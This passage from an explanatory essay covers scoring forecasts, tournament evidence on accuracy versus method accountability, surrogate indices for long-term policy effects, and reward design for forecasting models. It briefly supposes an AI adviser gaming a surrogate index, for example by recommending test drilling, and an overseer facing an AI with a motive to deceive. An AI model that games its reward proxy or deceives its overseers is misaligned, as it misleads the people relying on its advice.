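Baron and Hershey think that results are most useful when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. The overseer of a very capable AI system is in much the same position as that judge, and so has good reason to look at results. But as the example shows, a single policy failure is weak evidence, and people tend to treat it as strong.

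### Scoring many forecasts

One remedy is to have advisers write down probabilities in advance and then score many of them. A written forecast prevents hindsight bias about what the adviser expected, and a large number of forecasts reduces the effect of luck. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the result $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

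$$B=(p-y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

If the true probability is $q$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability, or their best estimate of it. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. If an event's true probability is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.25.

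A single result can easily favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 per cent while another says 90. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster has the smaller squared error, 0.01 against 0.09, and so wins 70 per cent of the time. After 100 independent questions like this, the accurate forecaster is ahead about 98 per cent of the time. A hundred questions about the same war or election would provide much less evidence, since one surprise could decide many of them.

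### Accuracy or method?

Intelligence agencies face this problem constantly. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out that politicians ask agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed threats. Tetlock and Mellers propose measuring accuracy in a way that rival political camps would accept.

Their research group later tested whether forecasters do better when they are held accountable for their accuracy or for their method. The experiment was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could update their forecasts until each question closed. Everyone in the main comparison first took a 90-minute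 forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to be scored on accuracy, on method or equally on both. Half of the method score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and reading linked news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated written explanations on how useful they were and how well they applied the course.

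| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the formula above. On this scale, a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.50. A separate group of unpaid forecasters scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them differently and given them no training.

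The gap between the two groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages. Individuals scored on method did worse than those scored on accuracy by about 0.02, mainly on questions that came later in the tournament. The gap in the averages may be larger because scoring people on the same guidelines led them to make similar mistakes, which averaging can't remove, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

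Method scoring's one clear advantage was that it produced explanations that more often persuaded readers to change their forecasts. Those changes were improvements 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. An organisation that needs its analysts to learn from one another might accept slightly worse forecasts in exchange.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined good method. They acknowledge that better guidelines might have helped the method group more. But three years of evidence supported the guidelines they used, which is more than most organisations have for their own, and in every group, people who reported using them were more accurate. Forecasters scored on method also learned how their questions had turned out, but they didn't get a regular accuracy score and had no reason to abandon the guidelines when something else worked better.

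Other experiments suggest that the task matters. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found across three studies that holding people accountable for their method improved their judgement on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not on tasks where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that having to explain one's method made no difference.

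Accountability of any kind can also fail. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't help on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made performance worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, "but it's not always good". It sometimes leads them to adopt the views of whoever they answer to. The tournament suited accuracy scoring unusually well because it produced more than a hundred clear results in ten months.

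Policy advice is also hard to judge because forecasts about rejected policies can't be scored. An adviser might forecast that unemployment will be below 5 per cent in two years if the government cuts a tax, and above 5 per cent if it doesn't. If the government cuts the tax, nobody can ever score the second forecast. An adviser could therefore be very accurate about the policies that governments adopt but badly wrong about the ones they reject. A government could test both forecasts by trying the policy in randomly chosen towns, but this works only for policies it can introduce town by town.

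### Predicting late effects from early ones

Randomised trials show what would have happened otherwise, but they don't make the results arrive sooner. Economists have a method for estimating a long-term effect from several short-term ones, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out formally. Suppose a charity gives cash to randomly chosen parents of eight-year-olds and wants to know how many more of the children will finish school at 18. After two years, it can measure only enrolment and test scores. It then takes three steps:

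1. Find records of other children that include both these early results and whether the child finished school, and fit an equation that predicts finishing school from the early results.
2. Use the equation to predict the chance of finishing school for each child in the trial. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average prediction for families who got the cash with the average for those who didn't.

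Suppose that, in the older records, being enrolled at age ten raises the predicted chance of finishing school by 30 percentage points, and each standard deviation of test scores raises it by 10. If the cash increases enrolment by 4 percentage points and scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the estimated long-term effect is 0.04 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2 percentage points.

The key assumption is *surrogacy*. Once the charity knows a child's early results $S$ and background $X$, knowing whether the family got the cash $W$ must say nothing more about the long-term outcome $Y$:

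$$W\perp Y\mid S,X.$$

The assumption would fail if the cash also made children more confident, and that confidence helped them finish school without affecting their enrolment or scores at ten. The method also requires *comparability*, meaning that early results predict later ones in the same way in both sets of children.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had followed 5,445 people there for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later results, fitted the index to data on 13,725 people from three other places in California, and used Riverside's early data to estimate the programme's nine-year effect there.

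| Early data used | Estimate if the early effect simply continued | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming it would continue gave an estimate almost twice the true figure. The surrogate index came very close to the true figure with 18 months of data.

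But an official watching the estimate rise from 4.2 to 6.1 points would not have known that it was about to level off. The surrogacy assumption can't be tested until the long-term results are in, and without it, the 18 months of data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The comparability assumption also could be checked only with the hidden results, and it failed, although the estimate was still accurate. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that a new job-training programme could use one.

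### Where the index goes wrong

The method did less well in a broader test. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine randomised trials in poorer countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with results 5 to 20 years later. The true effects averaged about 0.105 standard deviations, and the index typically gave estimates little more than half that size. Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

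They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That seems too generous for any single policy, because the errors varied a lot. For one of the better versions of the method, the average error was −0.050 and the standard deviation was 0.089. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate would exceed the true effect in nearly three cases out of ten.

Underestimates can also change which policy looks best. Suppose tutoring works mostly by raising test scores and preschool works mostly by improving social skills that nobody measures. The index would undervalue preschool far more than tutoring, and a government that relied on it could choose the worse programme. The clinic that misrecorded failures under only one treatment likewise had an error that affected one option more than the other.

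Hidden causes can push the estimate in the other direction. People who use a website heavily this week will probably still use it next year, partly because they have more free time. An index fitted to their records would overestimate how well a change that increases clicks keeps people on the site. The change might even drive people away in the long run, a reversal that statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths are a medical example. Both *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) propose corrections for hidden causes.

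Online companies have the most experience with this problem, since the large ones run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop with 26 experts, who largely agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. Two months is still very short by the standards of public policy, and the exceptions often involved quality:

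- Facebook removed some measures of quality from its ranking system for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Companies can run some of these experiments and check their shortcuts against the results, but a government with one school system seldom can.

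Using an index to train an AI adviser adds a risk that these checks don't cover. Test scores predict which children will finish school when schools teach normally. An adviser rewarded for raising the index might recommend drilling children for the test. That would raise their scores without the learning that usually goes with them, so the index would no longer predict whether they finish school.

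The surrogate index may still be a better target than the raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 study of how a company should choose customers to target, compared the two using 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach, whereas using the surrogate index gave better results. The test involved choosing a policy once, so it did not cover an agent that makes thousands of attempts to raise the score.

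### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also train a language model on forecasting questions whose answers are now known, as long as the model hasn't been exposed to the results. The reward is based on the Brier score, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. This is pure outcome feedback, and the model can't influence events that are already over.

The choice of training algorithm matters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, and half of a model's answers say 70 per cent while the other half say 90. The table shows the advantage each method gives to the 90 per cent answers.

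| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subtract the group average only** | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| **Also divide by the standard deviation** | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the average score correctly discourages overconfident answers, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the extra penalty for being badly wrong. Training then favors the answer that is more often closer to the result, so the model learns to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule can therefore produce overconfident forecasts if the algorithm rescales the scores. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't help, because all the answers are scored against the same result.

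Rewarding only right answers also gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident success, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their remedy gives extra weight to answers when the model wrongly predicted whether they would succeed. This reduced overconfidence on both tool-use tasks and science questions, but on the tool-use tasks, adding the extra weight at random produced more than half of the improvement. A checker could also grade these tasks immediately, so the results provide little evidence about forecasting events in the world.

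### From months to years

None of this evidence shows that skill at forecasting the next few months carries over to years or decades. The tournament couldn't test this because its questions closed within ten months. Some of the habits that predicted accuracy there also seem less useful over longer periods. Forecasters who updated often and followed the news did better, but a government deciding on preschool today can't wait for twenty years of updates.

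A developer could test a model's long-range forecasts without waiting years by training it only on text written before 2010 and asking it about 2020. Any later text left in the training data would make the model look better at forecasting than it is. The questions would also be less independent than they appear, because the COVID-19 pandemic alone would have determined many of the answers. A model that did well might have understood how societies change, or it might have been lucky about a few large events.

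Ought's proposal to split long-term questions into parts that people can judge now avoids the wait, but someone still has to know how the parts fit together. An adviser's early predictions can help to check this. If an adviser recommends preschool because better reading at seven will lead to higher earnings at thirty, it should also predict how much reading will improve. A failed prediction would count against the advice within a few years, but a successful one would support the earnings forecast only if better reading leads to higher pay, which can't be checked in these children for another two decades.
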